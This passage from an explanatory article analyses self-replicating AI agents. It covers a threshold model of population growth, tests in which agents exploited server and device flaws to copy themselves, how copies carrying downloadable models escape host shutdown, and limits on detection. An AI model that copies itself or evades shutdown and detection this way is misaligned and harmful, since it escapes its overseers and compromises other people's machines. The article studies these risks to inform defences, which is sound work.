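In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the group then reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4%. These gains add up, and above 463 agents the population grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. A laboratory that tested 16 agents and saw their number fall would wrongly conclude that a group of 1,000 was safe.

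The location of the threshold is very uncertain. The table changes one number at a time in Crawley and Tanaka's formula.

| Change to the example | Population threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | 90 |
| Losses per addition rise from 0.2 to 0.3 | 21,000 |
| β is 0.025 | 1,800 |
| β is 0.069 | 88 |

The last two rows use the lowest and highest values of β that Crawley and Tanaka estimated from one cybersecurity test. Each estimate is based on results for one, four and 16 agents, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extending the curves to larger groups. In the third row, a 50% increase in losses per addition raises the threshold about 45-fold, which is encouraging for defenders.

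Cooperation may also stop helping in large groups. If all the agents rely on one communication channel, their combined work may level off. In Crawley and Tanaka's version of this case, the threshold rises to about 550, and with a slightly lower β no population can grow. If crowding instead reduces their combined work, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

The model's most questionable assumption may be that a joint success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. This makes sense if one discovery, such as a flaw in widely used software, gives access to many machines. But if the group captures a single computer cluster with room for 50 agents, a population of 1,000 gains no more than a population of 100, even though it loses ten times as many members. The population would then stop growing at some size.

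Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and don't claim that any existing group of agents is near a threshold. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers in their theory, is to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and measure how success changes. They also recommend repeating the tests for every new generation of models, because more capable agents would need a smaller group to reach a threshold.

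### Weak targets, scarce hardware and shutdowns

All the tests used targets that were easier to attack than most real ones. Each of Palisade's servers had one simple flaw and no additional defences. Every machine in Guan and colleagues' network had at least one weakness, and no security software acted against the worm. The simulated household devices in Anthropic's test did not require a login.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed". Nolan reports that Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents and that the agents had instructions to spread. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman themselves describe the result as an upper bound on success in the real world.

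Kurtzer is right that this experiment involved no real break-ins. His criticism applies less to the other two studies, in which agents had to find a way into each machine. Guan and colleagues also gave their worm three targets with flaws that became public only after its language model was trained. The worm used public information about the flaws to take full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching known weaknesses would still help, but defenders might have only days to do it.

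The instruction to spread matters if the worry is agents copying themselves on their own initiative. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But criminals can tell agents to spread, and outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about that than about rogue AI.

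Hardware may be a stronger limit. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two powerful data-centre processors. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding suitable servers that are reachable and vulnerable. At the fastest rate in the example, a population would reach 5,000 in about 12 hours, so if only 5,000 such servers existed, growth would end within a day.

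Household devices are far more numerous, but they are slow. Anthropic's 15 TV boxes together produced 0.39 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, so an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to copy itself would take three days. At present, agents could therefore multiply within hours only on machines that are scarce. More efficient models would weaken this limit.

A company that hosts a model can shut off every agent that depends on it. This is a good defence against agents that use Claude or GPT through the internet, and it would also have worked in Anthropic's test, where one server directed everything. It does not work against copies that carry a downloadable model. In most of Palisade's successful runs, the files came directly from the attacking machine, so blocking downloads from a public website wouldn't have stopped them. Cloud companies could still look for large file transfers and unusual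 processor use, but both are routine in AI work.

Defenders also get better tools. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker reaches them. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, better security lowers the success rate, and faster detection raises the share of agents lost. They keep that share constant but suggest letting it rise with population size, since a larger population may be easier to detect.

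Defenders would probably also search harder for agents that caused serious trouble. Suppose that a population would grow by 6% per round without losses, and that defenders remove 1% of it per round plus another percentage point for every 1,000 agents. The population would level off at 5,000. The agents would remain a nuisance, and an exponential forecast from their early growth would be much too high.

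However, detection has to keep up with the growth. If a population on household devices doubled every three days and nobody noticed it for ten days, it would grow about tenfold in that time. Copies that spread every 30 to 60 minutes could take over most of the available servers before a human team had finished investigating the first copy.

### More copies and better copies

Growth in the number of copies is easy to confuse with growth in the capability of each copy. The number of copies can compound because each copy can make more. The rise from 6% to 81% across the Claude models was an increase in capability per copy, and it happened because Anthropic released better models.

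A higher success rate makes the number of agents double faster, but the gains shrink as the rate approaches 100%. At one attempt every 50 minutes, raising the success rate from 6% to 81% shortens the doubling time from about ten hours to 58 minutes. Raising it from 81% to 100% shortens the doubling time only to 50 minutes. After that, better models would matter mainly because they could capture machines that earlier ones could not, or run on cheaper hardware.

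Zhou and Freeman's warning is mostly about capability. They expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if improvement continues at its past rate, though according to The Dispute Index they call this a rough estimate. At that level, small models might be able to start copying themselves from device to device. Zhou and Freeman also estimate that the number of copies could then double in days. Either forecast could be wrong without affecting the other.

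The two kinds of growth could also reinforce each other. Nolan reports that when small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If this were the only step that could fail, one agent would become 41 after ten rounds at a constant 45%, or about 140 if the rate rose evenly to 84% over those rounds. An exponential forecast based on the first doubling time would then be too low.

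Each kind of growth therefore needs its own measurements. Test scores can rise without any copies existing outside the laboratory, or stay flat while an existing population keeps doubling.
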